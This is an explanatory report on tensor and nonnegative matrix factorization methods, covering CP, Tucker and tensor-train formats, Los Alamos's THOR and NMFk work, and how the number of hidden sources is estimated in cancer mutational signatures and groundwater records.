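# Tensor factorization research at Los Alamos and the THOR framework

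## Matrices, tensors and the cost of many dimensions

Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation (THOR) is a computational framework for evaluating integrals and solving differential equations in many variables. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory developed it with the University of New Mexico. It uses factorization to replace one enormous array of numbers with a product of small ones, which the laboratory's *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025) calls "a chain of smaller, connected components". A sum over two variables shows why this helps. Suppose each variable takes 100 values and every term has the form a(i) × b(j). Computing the sum directly means adding 10,000 products. But the total also equals the sum of the a's times the sum of the b's, which takes only 198 additions and one multiplication. With 100 such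 variables, the direct sum has 10²⁰⁰ terms, too many for any computer, while the factored version needs about 10,000 additions and 99 multiplications.

Few functions of practical interest split into a single product like this, but many can be written, at least approximately, as a combination of a few products. The methods below find and use such combinations.

### Factoring a table

A matrix is a table of numbers with two indices, one for the row and one for the column. To factor a matrix X is to write it as the product WH of two thinner matrices. If X has n rows and m columns, then W has n rows and r columns, H has r rows and m columns, and each entry of X becomes a sum of r products:

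X(i, j) ≈ W(i, 1) H(1, j) + W(i, 2) H(2, j) + … + W(i, r) H(r, j)

The rank of X is the smallest r that makes this an equality. The factors hold r(n + m) numbers and the table holds nm, so a 1,000-by-1,000 table of rank 2 can be stored as 4,000 numbers instead of a million.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) applies to tables without negative entries, and it forbids negative entries in W and H as well. In one standard version, which Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed, the task is to choose nonnegative W and H that minimize the squared error

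‖X − WH‖² = the sum over all i and j of (X(i, j) − (WH)(i, j))²

Lee and Seung's procedure starts from a nonnegative guess for W and H. It multiplies each entry of H by the matching entry of WᵀX and divides it by the matching entry of WᵀWH, where the superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. It then updates W in the same way and repeats. Every multiplier is nonnegative, so the entries stay nonnegative, and Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises. They could not guarantee the smallest possible error, because the error is a bowl-shaped function of W or H when the other is fixed, but not of both together. Different starting guesses can therefore end in different local minima.

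A small example can be factored by hand. Three liquid samples glow under a lamp, and an instrument records their brightness at three wavelengths:

| | Wavelength 1 | Wavelength 2 | Wavelength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Sample 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sample 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Sample 3 is three times the pattern (4, 1, 0). Taking two copies of that pattern away from sample 1 leaves (0, 2, 3), and taking one copy away from sample 2 leaves (0, 4, 6), which is twice (0, 2, 3). Two patterns therefore account for the whole table, and its rank is 2. H has the rows (4, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 3), and W has the rows (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). A chemist would read H as the spectra of two compounds and W as the amount of each compound in each sample. (The factors hold twelve numbers and the table only nine. Compression pays off only for larger tables.)

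If negative numbers are allowed, the patterns (4, 3, 3) and (4, −1, −3) reproduce the same table equally well. Each sample then contains 1.5 units of the first pattern, plus 0.5, −0.5 or 1.5 units of the second. But a compound can't emit a negative amount of light or be present in a negative amount. Principal components analysis, a much older way to factor data, also produces patterns with negative numbers, which Lee and Seung describe as relying on cancellations. Nonnegative patterns can only add up, so each could be a real ingredient.

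It is only a chance, because the table above has other nonnegative factorizations. The patterns (4, 1, 0) and (4, 5, 6) also work, with sample 1 equal to 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. In this factorization sample 2 is a pure compound, but it could equally be a mixture, and we can't tell which from the table alone. A sample of the second compound on its own would settle the question, as would another kind of measurement.

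### From tables to tensors

In this field, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list of numbers has one index, and a matrix has two. Physicists and engineers use the word differently, for quantities such as the stress in a material. The number of indices is the tensor's order, which this report also calls the number of dimensions.

Real fluorescence measurements have three dimensions: the sample, the wavelength of the lamp (excitation) and the wavelength the instrument records (emission). *Tensors and Their Subparts*, the opening chapter of a textbook by the mathematicians Grey Ballard and Tamara Kolda, includes a data set of 18 samples measured at 251 emission and 21 excitation wavelengths. It contains 94,878 numbers, although the samples are mixtures of just three compounds.

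An array of that size fits on any computer, but each further index multiplies the size. An array with three indices of 512 values each takes one gigabyte at eight bytes per number, a fourth index raises that to 512 gigabytes, and a fifth to 256 terabytes. In general, d indices of n values each give nᵈ entries, an exponential growth known as the curse of dimensionality.

The curse of dimensionality affects integrals because a computer usually evaluates an integral as a weighted sum over a grid. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, the Los Alamos paper behind THOR's best-known result, Truong, Nebgen and colleagues (2025) give the example of 100 variables with 100 grid points each, which makes a grid of 10²⁰⁰ points. A machine that performs 10¹² operations per second would need at least 2 × 10¹⁸⁸ seconds, about 4.6 × 10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe. A coarser grid does not solve the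 problem, since even two points per variable give 2¹⁰⁰ points, or roughly 10³⁰.

### Three formats for a tensor

Matrix factorization carries over to tensors in more than one way. The most direct is the CP format, short for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, two names that psychologists gave it in 1970. It writes a tensor as a sum of outer products, that is, of arrays whose every entry is a product of one number per index. For three indices:

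X(i, j, k) ≈ a₁(i) b₁(j) c₁(k) + a₂(i) b₂(j) c₂(k) + … + aᵣ(i) bᵣ(j) cᵣ(k)

For a tensor with d indices of n values each, the format with r terms stores dnr numbers. The smallest r that represents the tensor exactly is its rank, also called the CP rank to distinguish it from other ranks.

Kolda and Bader explain in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* that the CP form of a tensor is often unique apart from the order and scaling of its terms, whereas a matrix of rank 2 or more always has many different factorizations unless one adds conditions. They give a sufficient condition for uniqueness due to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. For two compounds and three indices, it requires only that the compounds differ in their emission spectra, differ in their excitation spectra, and do not occur in the same proportion in every sample. Under these conditions, the ambiguity in the small table above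 would disappear.

The CP rank itself is hard to find. Computing it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Kolda and Bader mention one 9-by-9-by-9 tensor whose rank, when they wrote in 2008, mathematicians had only narrowed down to between 18 and 23. Approximation can fail too, even for a function as plain as x + y + z. On a grid this function has CP rank 3. Yet for any large number α,

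α(1 + x/α)(1 + y/α)(1 + z/α) − α = x + y + z + (xy + xz + yz)/α + xyz/α²

The left side has only two terms, and it approaches x + y + z as α grows. No two-term approximation is the best, because a large enough α always gives a better one. But as α grows, the two terms become huge and nearly cancel, and a computer that keeps about sixteen digits loses accuracy in the subtraction.

The Tucker format, which the psychologist Ledyard Tucker developed in the 1960s, avoids this instability. It keeps a small core array G and one factor matrix per index:

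X(i, j, k) ≈ the sum over all p, q and s of G(p, q, s) U(i, p) V(j, q) W(k, s)

If each of p, q and s runs from 1 to r, a tensor with d indices needs dnr numbers for the factor matrices and rᵈ for the core. With three indices, n = 100 and r = 5, this reduces a million entries to 1,625 numbers. But the core still grows exponentially with d, so the curse of dimensionality returns when there are many indices. With 100 indices, the core alone has 2¹⁰⁰ entries even at r = 2.

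The tensor train (TT) gets rid of the large core. Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, assigned a small matrix to every value of every index and obtained each entry of the tensor by multiplying the matrices in order. For four indices:

X(i, j, k, l) ≈ G₁(i) G₂(j) G₃(k) G₄(l)

Here G₁(i) is a single row, G₄(l) is a single column, and the matrices between them are r × r. Stacking the matrices for one index gives a three-index array called a core. The TT ranks are the sizes of the dimensions that neighboring cores share. A tensor train with all ranks equal to r stores (d − 2)nr² + 2nr numbers.

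For example, the function x + y + z can be written as the row (x, 1) times the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 0) and (y, 1) times the column with entries 1 and z. The row times the matrix is (x + y, 1), and that times the column is x + y + z. Each additional variable adds another copy of the middle matrix, with that variable in place of y, so the sum of 100 variables is an exact tensor train of rank 2, with no huge numbers to cancel.

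For 100 variables on 100 grid points each, with r = 2, the counts are as follows.

| Format | Numbers stored | For d = n = 100 and r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full array | nᵈ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| CP | dnr | 20,000 |
| Tucker | dnr + rᵈ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Tensor train | (d − 2)nr² + 2nr | 39,600 |

Accuracy at the same r differs between rows. Ballard and Kolda (2025) point out in *Tensor Decompositions for Data Science* that a Tucker decomposition approximates a tensor better than a tensor train of equivalent rank does.

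Once a function is in tensor-train form, summing it over the whole grid is easy. Adding up the matrices within each core leaves 100 small matrices, which are then multiplied together. At rank 2, this takes about 40,000 additions and 400 multiplications instead of 10²⁰⁰ evaluations. For an integral, each matrix is multiplied by the weight of its grid point before the matrices are added.

Unlike the CP rank, the TT ranks are ordinary matrix ranks. The k-th TT rank is the rank of the matrix formed by letting the first k indices number the rows and the remaining indices number the columns. Oseledets turned this into an algorithm, TT-SVD, which uses the singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the best approximation of a matrix at any given rank. The algorithm lays the tensor out as a matrix with the first index as rows, splits it into a thin left factor and a remainder, and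 keeps the left factor as the first core. It then rearranges the remainder so that the link and the second index together number the rows, splits again, and continues down the chain. For a tensor with d indices, the error is at most √(d − 1) times the smallest error possible with the same TT ranks, a factor of about 10 for 100 indices.

TT-SVD needs the full array as input, so it can't be used on one with 10²⁰⁰ entries. The TT-cross algorithm handles such cases by building a tensor train from selected entries. Truong and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ivan Oseledets and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov for this algorithm.

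None of these tools originated at Los Alamos. Oseledets worked at the Institute of Numerical Mathematics of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, and he and Tyrtyshnikov published early work on the tensor train in 2009. Physicists and chemists already knew the same format as matrix product states, and Ballard and Kolda describe the tensor train as a rediscovery. CP is older still, and Kolda and Bader trace it to the mathematician Frank Hitchcock in 1927. The Los Alamos group contributed mostly by adapting the formats to particular problems.

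### Why the rank has to stay low

The figure of 39,600 assumes r = 2. Storage grows with the square of the rank, so the same train needs about 98 million numbers at rank 100 and nearly a trillion at rank 10,000. The format does not keep the rank low, and according to *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025), the rank of a general tensor grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ballard and Kolda work out the worst case, in which a single core in the middle of the train is as large as the original tensor. A tensor train therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality only when the tensor or function it represents has a suitable structure.

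The rank at a cut roughly measures how strongly the variables on one side depend on those on the other, so the order of the variables matters. For example, a function of 100 variables in 50 pairs could be the product of one factor of the form 1 + xy for each pair. If the two members of each pair are adjacent in the train, no rank exceeds 2 and the train fits in a computer. If all the x's come before all the y's, the middle cut separates every pair and the rank there is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, so the train for the same function is too large to store.

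### Finding features and compressing functions

People factor arrays for two quite different purposes, and the history of the Los Alamos work divides along this line.

One purpose is to find latent features, patterns or sources that nobody measured directly. The researcher starts with an existing array of measurements, often noisy, and wants the factors themselves, which in the fluorescence example are the spectra and the amounts of each compound. Nonnegativity and uniqueness matter a great deal here, because a factor that could equally well have come out differently is weak evidence of a real source. The number of terms is also a finding, because it gives the number of sources, but it is difficult to establish. Extra terms can always fit some of the noise, and Kolda and Bader warn that with noisy data the rank cannot be determined from the quality of the fit alone. Choosing the number of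 terms was the first problem the Los Alamos group took up.

The other purpose is to compress a known function so that one can calculate with it. A formula or program supplies any entry on request, so the full array is never held in memory, and there is no hidden source to discover. A higher rank requires more storage and computation, so the rank is kept as low as the required accuracy allows. The cores need not be interpretable, and individually they have little meaning, because one can multiply a core by an invertible matrix and the next core by its inverse without changing any entry of the tensor. THOR uses this kind of compression to calculate the configurational integral, from which the pressure and free energy of a crystal follow.

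The choice of format tends to depend on the purpose. *Tensors and Their Subparts* presents CP as more useful for interpretation and Tucker as a means of compression, though the division is loose, and the Los Alamos group has also used nonnegative tensor trains on large data sets. *SmartTensors AI*, Los Alamos National Laboratory's web page for the group's software suite, lists both kinds of work, including patterns in genomic data, malware analysis, high-dimensional integrals and partial differential equations. The group began by searching for latent features in the early 2010s and published its work on high-dimensional integrals about a decade later.

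## 2013 to 2014: Counting hidden sources in cancer genomes and groundwater

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires the user to choose the number of latent features, r, in advance. The algorithm returns r patterns for any r, and the quality of the fit alone is not enough to choose r. The Los Alamos group took its method for choosing r from cancer research, where *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. The first author, Ludmil Alexandrov, was at the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute in England, and none of his coauthors worked at Los Alamos. A year later, Boian Alexandrov and Velimir Vesselinov of Los Alamos adapted the method and its code to water levels in wells. Both versions repeat the factorization many times and look for a value of r at which the runs agree.

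### Many factorizations of one table

Runs can disagree because the same table usually has many factorizations. If WH reproduces a table X, then so does another pair of factors for every invertible r-by-r matrix C:

WH = (WC)(C⁻¹H)

The product of C and C⁻¹ is the identity matrix, so the error does not change. Some choices of C only reorder or rescale the patterns, which is harmless. Others blend the patterns, and WC and C⁻¹H are then an equally valid NMF as long as neither contains a negative number.

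The small fluorescence table above is an example. Its first factorization had the patterns (4, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 3). If C has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), then C⁻¹ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). C⁻¹H then has the rows (4, 1, 0) and (4, 5, 6), and WC has the rows (1.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (3, 0), which is the second factorization. There is also a continuous range of factorizations between these two, because the second pattern can be (4s, 2 + s, 3) for any s from 0 to 0.5 and still fit the table perfectly. The first pattern is fixed because sample 3 emits nothing at wavelength 3, and only (4, 1, 0) makes that entry zero.

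Finding the whole range of possible solutions by hand is feasible only for tiny tables. *Non-negative matrix factorization for cancer genomics* (Laursen, 2024) includes an algorithm that samples this range for any r.

Runs that start from different random guesses can end at different values of s with the same error. The 2013 method measures this scatter, which a researcher can observe without knowing the true answer.

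### Mutational signatures and the 2013 method

A cancer cell carries thousands of mutations from many causes, such as ultraviolet light, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair. Each cause tends to produce some types of mutation more than others, and this mix is its mutational signature. Alexandrov and colleagues mostly worked with 96 types of mutation. There are six kinds of single-letter substitution in DNA, and each can have any of four letters on each side, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 types.

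The data form a table M with one row for each mutation type and one column for each genome. NMF approximates M as the product PE. Each column of P is a signature, scaled to add up to 1 so that its entries are the probabilities of the mutation types. Each entry of E is the number of mutations that one process caused in one genome. The paper compares the task to separating the voices at a party using recordings from several microphones, each of which picks up the voices at different volumes.

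For a given number of signatures N, the method first removes the rarest mutation types, which together make up at most 1% of all mutations. It then resamples the data at random, keeping each genome's total the same. For a genome with 5,000 mutations, it draws 5,000 new ones in the original proportions, so a type that occurred 100 times might now occur 93 or 108 times. A pattern that depends on chance variation in the counts is unlikely to reappear consistently when the resampling is repeated.

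The next step is NMF itself, which starts from a random guess and improves it with Lee and Seung's multiplicative update. For example, with a single source and a table of two entries, 8 and 4, the starting guess might be W = (1, 1) and H = 3, which estimates both entries as 3. The update multiplies H by WᵀX/WᵀWH, which is 12/6, so H becomes 6. It then multiplies the entries of W by 48/36 and 24/36, giving W = (4/3, 2/3), and the product is exactly (8, 4). Real tables need far more steps. The Sanger group let each run continue until 10,000 successive iterations had brought no change, up to a limit of a million. Because the update only multiplies, an entry that reaches exactly zero stays zero, which is another way the starting guess can affect the result.

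The method repeats the resampling and factorization, usually 400 to 500 times. The researchers increased the number of runs until doubling it no longer noticeably changed the average signatures.

With N = 10, 400 runs produce 4,000 signatures in no consistent order. A variant of k-means clustering sorts them into ten groups. Ordinary k-means assigns each item to the nearest group center, recomputes each center as the average of its members, and repeats. The Sanger version measures closeness by cosine similarity, which for two signatures A and B is

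sim(A, B) = (the sum of A(k)B(k) over all types k) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's entries. It equals 1 for identical signatures and 0 for signatures with no mutation type in common. The average of each group becomes one of the final signatures.

To judge how well the runs agree, the method uses the silhouette width, a standard measure of how tight and how well separated clusters are. For one signature it is

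(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a signature's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.40, the silhouette width is 0.95. A value near 0 means the signature lies between two groups, and a negative value means it is closer to the neighboring group than to its own. The average over all groups measures the reproducibility of the whole solution.

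The method repeats this procedure for every N from 1 to one less than the smaller dimension of the table. It also computes the squared error between M and the product of the averaged factors. The researcher then picks an N with a high silhouette width and a low error. The paper set no numerical limit for either, so the researcher must use judgment when the two conflict. Landy, Basava and Parmigiani (2025) call this kind of selection "potentially subjective" in *bayesNMF*.

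### Ten simulated signatures and 21 breast cancers

Alexandrov and colleagues first tried the method on 100 simulated genomes, each with 500 to 50,000 mutations from ten known signatures plus random noise. The solutions were reproducible for every N from two to ten. The error fell substantially up to ten signatures but not beyond ten, so the rule selected ten, the correct number. The average silhouette width was above 0.96, and the recovered signatures had an average cosine similarity above 0.98 to the true ones.

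This is a good result, although the simulated mutations followed the same additive model that NMF assumes. In further simulations, the method needed 100 genomes to recover 15 signatures and at least 200 to recover 20. Signatures responsible for less than 5% of the mutations were difficult to distinguish. The method also needed fewer mutations in total when each genome contained more of them. It could recover five signatures from 50 genomes with an average of 480 mutations each, about 25,000 in total, but when the average was 96, it needed at least 500 genomes and twice as many mutations in total.

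The results were less settled for real genomes. In an earlier analysis of 21 breast cancer genomes, the Sanger researchers had reported five signatures, A to E. The new method found only four in the same genomes. These resembled A, B, D and E, and most of signature C had merged into the one that resembled D. The authors concluded that 21 genomes were too few to establish the fifth signature under the stricter procedure and acknowledged "some vulnerability to underlying methodological changes".

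The number also changed with the way they described the mutations:

| Data | Mutation types | Signatures found |
|---|---|---|
| 21 breast cancer genomes | 96 | 4 |
| The same, with four more classes of mutation | 100 | 5 |
| The same, distinguishing the two DNA strands | 192 | 4 |
| The same, with two neighboring letters on each side | 1,536 | 3 |
| 100 breast cancer exomes (the protein-coding 1% of the genome) | 96 | 2 |

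The fifth signature in the second row consists mainly of kataegis, dense local clusters of mutations that the 96 types do not record separately. In the fourth row the same mutations are spread over 16 times as many types, so each count is smaller and the resampled tables vary more. The exomes contain about 7,000 mutations, roughly 25 times fewer than the whole genomes. Each row gives the number of signatures that the method could separate reproducibly with the data it had, which is not simply the number of processes at work in breast cancer.

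### Water levels in wells

Water levels in a well respond to several influences at once, including precipitation, infiltration, groundwater pumping and barometric pressure (Vesselinov and Alexandrov, 2014, *Model-free data analysis for source separation based on Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*). Hydrologists want to separate these influences because they can learn about the aquifer from its response to each one. They usually build a physical model of the ground and adjust it until it matches the records, which requires knowing the causes beforehand.

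Boian Alexandrov and Vesselinov treated the problem as another case of mixed signals and published the study in *Water Resources Research* in 2014. They replaced genomes with wells and mutation types with days. Each latent feature describes how one influence changes over time, and the mixing factor gives its strength at each well. They named the method NMFk, for NMF combined with k-means.

Like the Sanger group, they ran NMF many times for each candidate number of sources and compared the reproducibility and error of the results. They chose two sources, one matching barometric pressure and the other groundwater pumping.

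The comparison with known causes is the most convincing part of the study. The factorization used only the water levels, so stability alone could not have shown that the two patterns were physical influences rather than blends of them. Cancer researchers often cannot make such a check. Alexandrov and colleagues could attribute one of their breast cancer signatures to a fairly well understood chemical change in DNA, but did not know the processes behind the others.

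The number of wells limits how well such a study can test the counting rule. With four wells, for example, a four-source fit can be perfect simply because each well's own record can serve as a source. That leaves a meaningful choice only among one, two and three sources. Two strong, familiar influences are also easier to find than a weak one, such as a slow leak from a distant canyon.

Vesselinov and Alexandrov called the approach "model-free", meaning that it needs no physical model of the aquifer. It still makes assumptions about how the signals combine. With two sources, the record at well j on day t is

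X(t, j) ≈ W(t, 1) H(1, j) + W(t, 2) H(2, j)

The contributions add up, and each source acts on every well on the same day and with the same shape, varying only in strength from well to well. A change in air pressure may come close to this over a few kilometers. The effect of a pump, however, spreads through the ground, so a distant well responds later and more gradually than a near one.

A delay can change the number of sources the method finds. Suppose one source produces a single pulse, which reaches one well on the first day and another well on the second. The records over three days are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the table has rank 2, and NMF needs two patterns to describe one source. The documentation for *NMFk*, the group's later software package, lists a 2018 paper on an unknown number of sources whose signals arrive with delays.

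### When a stable answer is wrong

A high silhouette width shows that the runs gave similar results, but those results can still be wrong. In the simplest case, two causes always occur in the same proportion. The table then contains only their sum, so no factorization can separate them, and every run returns the same blend. Alexandrov and colleagues gave the example of tobacco smoke, which contains about 60 chemicals that cause mutations. If all the patients smoked the same brand, the method would find a single signature for the whole mixture. Whether to count the mixture as one source or 60 depends on the purpose of the study.

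Causes that vary independently can also merge if their patterns are similar. Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* with SigProfilerExtractor, the successor to the 2013 program. As *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* describes, the program by default tries every number of signatures from 1 to 25, factors 100 resampled versions of the data for each, and takes the centers of stable clusters as its answer. It also uses a different measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which suits counts better than squared error does.

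Pancotti and colleagues simulated tumors with 5,000 mutations each from signatures in the standard catalog. One group of six signatures was nearly flat, with mutations spread over almost all 96 types. Another group of five had sharper patterns that resembled one another. With 200 tumors and only one of the groups present, the program identified every signature in nine of ten simulated data sets. When the tumors contained both groups, 11 signatures in all, the results were very different:

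| Simulated tumors | Data sets with all 11 signatures identified | Average silhouette width | Lowest silhouette width of any signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The most stable answers in the table are all wrong, because with a few hundred tumors the program did not separate the similar signatures within each group and returned the same incomplete answer almost every time. At 3,000 tumors it began to tell the signatures apart, but this was difficult, so the runs disagreed more. The error was more than three times as large with 200 tumors as with 10,000, which gives some warning, but someone who has only 200 tumors can't make that comparison.

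The average silhouette width is 0.81 both at 5,000 tumors, where the program always failed, and at 10,000, where it usually succeeded. Many researchers use a fixed threshold for this average. *FGFR4-associated APOBEC3 mutagenesis characterizes HER2-enriched subtype of human breast cancer*, a 2026 study, ran 500 factorizations for each number of signatures from 1 to 10 and required at least 0.80. Such a threshold helps exclude unstable solutions, but in the simulations the wrong answers would have passed it at every sample size.

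The number of signatures also depends on the program. In 2020 the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes, an international consortium, ran two programs, SigProfiler and SignatureAnalyzer, on its 2,780 cancer genomes. SigProfiler is a later version of the Sanger method. SignatureAnalyzer uses a statistical penalty to remove signatures that the data do not support, so it sets the number as part of the fit. In tumors with ordinary numbers of mutations, SigProfiler found 31 signatures and SignatureAnalyzer found 35. In the small group of tumors with extremely many mutations, SigProfiler found 13 additional signatures and SignatureAnalyzer found 25.

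Both programs had done well on simulated data, and their errors usually came from choosing the wrong number of signatures. The consortium concluded that researchers can seldom fully automate this choice. It also drew on laboratory experiments, knowledge of DNA repair and comparisons between groups of tumors. Of the 67 single-letter signatures it extracted from all its data, it considered 49 likely to be biological. In the larger data set, the earlier signature of ultraviolet light also split into four, possibly because the light damages DNA in more than one way.

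Landy and colleagues compared SignatureAnalyzer with their own program, bayesNMF, on the consortium's data. SignatureAnalyzer often found twice as many signatures, and in skin melanoma it found 76, against 10 for bayesNMF. The true number in real tumors is unknown, but simulations gave some indication of which program was more accurate. With comparable settings, SignatureAnalyzer tended to find too many signatures when the true number was low or high, and bayesNMF tended to find too few when it was high. The signatures bayesNMF reported were more often correct. The authors therefore suspect that many of the 76 are spurious.

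Programs still disagree when the signatures are known in advance and they only have to estimate how much each one contributes. In *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting*, Sliacky and Kovacova (2026) ran five programs on the same 427 tumor samples. Two of them, musicatk and Sigminer, agreed almost perfectly, while the results of a third, sigfit, had a cosine similarity below 0.25 to those of every other program. The programs used their own built-in catalogs of signatures, which may explain part of the difference. The study did not test how well the programs count new signatures.

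More fundamentally, the additive model is only approximately true. Xue, Miller and colleagues, in *Robust Discovery of Mutational Signatures Using Power Posteriors*, simulated tumors that departed from it slightly. In one version, 2% of the mutations in each tumor came from a pattern unique to that tumor. In another, every signature varied a little between tumors, as it might if patients smoked different brands of cigarette. In a third, the counts had twice the expected variance. Under these conditions, SigProfilerExtractor tended to miss true signatures and SignatureAnalyzer tended to distort them. In the simulated liver cancers, SigProfilerExtractor missed SBS1, one of the signatures used to generate the data.

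In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain why more data do not necessarily improve estimates of the number of sources. Many statistical methods choose the number that best predicts the data. If a real signature varies between tumors, a model with one fixed version of it will never fit exactly. With enough tumors, adding a second, slightly different copy improves the predictions, and later a third does too. The estimated number of sources therefore keeps growing with the size of the data set. Methods based on the stability of repeated runs are less prone to this, but Li and colleagues, citing experiments by Xue and colleagues, note that these methods tend to find too few sources.

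Li and colleagues did not include a stability method in their own comparison, partly because of the computing time. They tested the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a good fit but penalizes complexity, and parallel analysis, which keeps only components stronger than those in randomly shuffled data. On simulated breast cancers, BIC always selected the largest number of signatures tested, even when the model was exactly right. Parallel analysis selected two, which was too few. Their formula may partly explain the BIC result, because it applies only one small penalty per signature. The version in bayesNMF penalizes every number in the two factors, and it selects too few signatures when there are many.

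Li and colleagues' own criterion accepts a number of sources once each source matches its share of the data to within a chosen tolerance. For the simulated cancers it selected seven or eight signatures, among the largest numbers at which the recovered signatures were still reasonably accurate. In an aerial image of a city, where each pixel mixes the light reflected by several materials, it found five materials, while BIC found seven and parallel analysis found three. The reference data for this image come in versions with four, five and six materials. Li and colleagues used the version with five because none of the NMF algorithms they tried could recover the sixth, a metal present in only a small part of the scene. The right tolerance depends on how far the real sources depart from the model. When no similar data set with known sources exists, they can offer only a rule of thumb for setting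 it, and they doubt that a fully general solution is possible.

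## 2015 to 2019: Adding physical laws and more dimensions

The version of NMFk that Boian Alexandrov and Vesselinov applied to water levels in 2014 contains no physics. It is therefore easy to use on any table of nonnegative numbers, but one source can look like two if its signal reaches two wells at different times. In the following years, the Los Alamos group wrote versions that include some physics, such as a finite signal speed or the equation for a spreading contaminant. They also extended the method to tensors to analyze measurements indexed by place, time and chemical without first flattening them into a table.

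### Signals that arrive late

Iliev, Stanev and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for identification of unknown number of sources*, gave every pair of sensor and source its own delay, τ. With K sources, the record at sensor j at time t is

X(j, t) ≈ W(j, 1) H(1, t − τ(j, 1)) + … + W(j, K) H(K, t − τ(j, K))

Here H(1, t) is the signal of the first source, W(j, 1) is its strength at sensor j, and τ(j, 1) is its delay in reaching that sensor. If all delays are zero, the model is ordinary NMF. With delays of 0 and 1, one pattern is enough to describe the pulse in the earlier example, which reached two wells a day apart.

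The algorithm finds the delays along with W and H by switching between time and frequency, a technique that Iliev and colleagues took from earlier work on NMF with shifts. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and delaying a wave changes only its phase. For a record of M time steps, a delay of τ steps multiplies the wave with frequency number f by exp(−2πifτ/M), where i is the square root of −1. The delays therefore become simple factors in the mixing matrix at each frequency.

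Iliev and colleagues then chose the number of sources much as in NMFk, by clustering the results of, for example, 1,000 runs for each candidate number. Before clustering, they discarded the 10% of runs with the worst fit and those with implausible delays. A signal can't take longer to cross the array than the largest distance between two sensors divided by the signal's speed. If the speed is unknown, the method instead limits the relative spread of the delays.

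The delays also contain information about where the sources are. Suppose a signal travels at 0.5 km per second and reaches one sensor four seconds before another. The source must then be 2 km closer to the first sensor, which places it somewhere on a curve. Other sensors give other curves, and the source is where they cross. Since the estimated delays are not exact, Iliev and colleagues looked for the source positions and the common speed v that minimize the sum, over all sources and sensors, of

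(τ − τ* − (r − r*)/v)² / (σ² + σ*²)

In this formula, r is the distance from the source to the sensor, and σ is how much the estimated delay varies between runs. The asterisk marks the values for the sensor that the signal reached first.

All the test data were synthetic, so the right answers were known. The method found the correct number of sources in tests with three sources and 18 sensors and with four sources and 24 sensors. To test how well it located sources, Iliev and colleagues used 16 sensors in a grid and three sources, once inside the grid and once outside it. The method found three sources both times. Five of the six estimated positions were within 0.02 of the true coordinates, and the sixth was (3.11, 6.95) instead of (3, 7).

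The stated uncertainties are much less reliable than the positions. For one source, the true y coordinate was 3 and the estimate was 2.99, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.000003. The method calculates uncertainty from the scatter between runs, so it misses any error common to all of them, which probably explains the discrepancy here.

The algorithm still had trouble recovering similar signals. With three dissimilar signals, more than 70% of individual runs recovered them. This fell to around 30% when two of the signals had a cosine similarity above 0.6, and to 10% when the similarity was above 0.8. The algorithm can treat two nearly identical sources as one and still fit the data reasonably well, just as programs for mutational signatures merge similar signatures.

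### Contaminants that spread

A delay describes a signal that keeps its shape as it travels, which is a good approximation for many sound, radio and seismic waves. A contaminant in groundwater behaves differently. It drifts with the water (advection) and also spreads out (diffusion and dispersion), so a distant well records a lower and broader pulse than a near one. Stanev, Iliev and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of release sources in advection-diffusion system by machine learning*, built this behavior into the factorization. Their starting point was the advection-diffusion equation for a thin, uniform aquifer:

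∂C/∂t = D₁ ∂²C/∂x² + D₂ ∂²C/∂y² − u ∂C/∂x + Q

C is the concentration and Q describes the sources. The water flows in the x direction at speed u, and D₁ and D₂ determine how fast the contaminant spreads along and across the flow. If a source releases one unit of contaminant at a single point and instant, the solution is known exactly. It is called the Green's function of the equation:

G(x, y, t) = 1/(4πt√(D₁D₂)) × exp(−(x − ut)²/(4D₁t)) × exp(−y²/(4D₂t))

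This is a bell-shaped cloud that moves with the water. Stanev and colleagues used u = 0.05 km per year, D₁ = 0.005 square kilometers per year and D₂ = 0.00125 square kilometers per year. After 10 years, the center of the cloud has moved 500 meters, and its standard deviation is 316 meters along the flow and 158 meters across it. After 40 years, the center has moved 2 km, and the cloud is twice as wide in both directions as at 10 years, with a quarter of the peak concentration.

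The equation is linear, so the clouds from several releases simply add up. For sources with strengths q₁, q₂ and so on, the record at well j is

X(j, t) ≈ q₁ G(xⱼ − x₁, yⱼ − y₁, t − t₁) + q₂ G(xⱼ − x₂, yⱼ − y₂, t − t₂) + …

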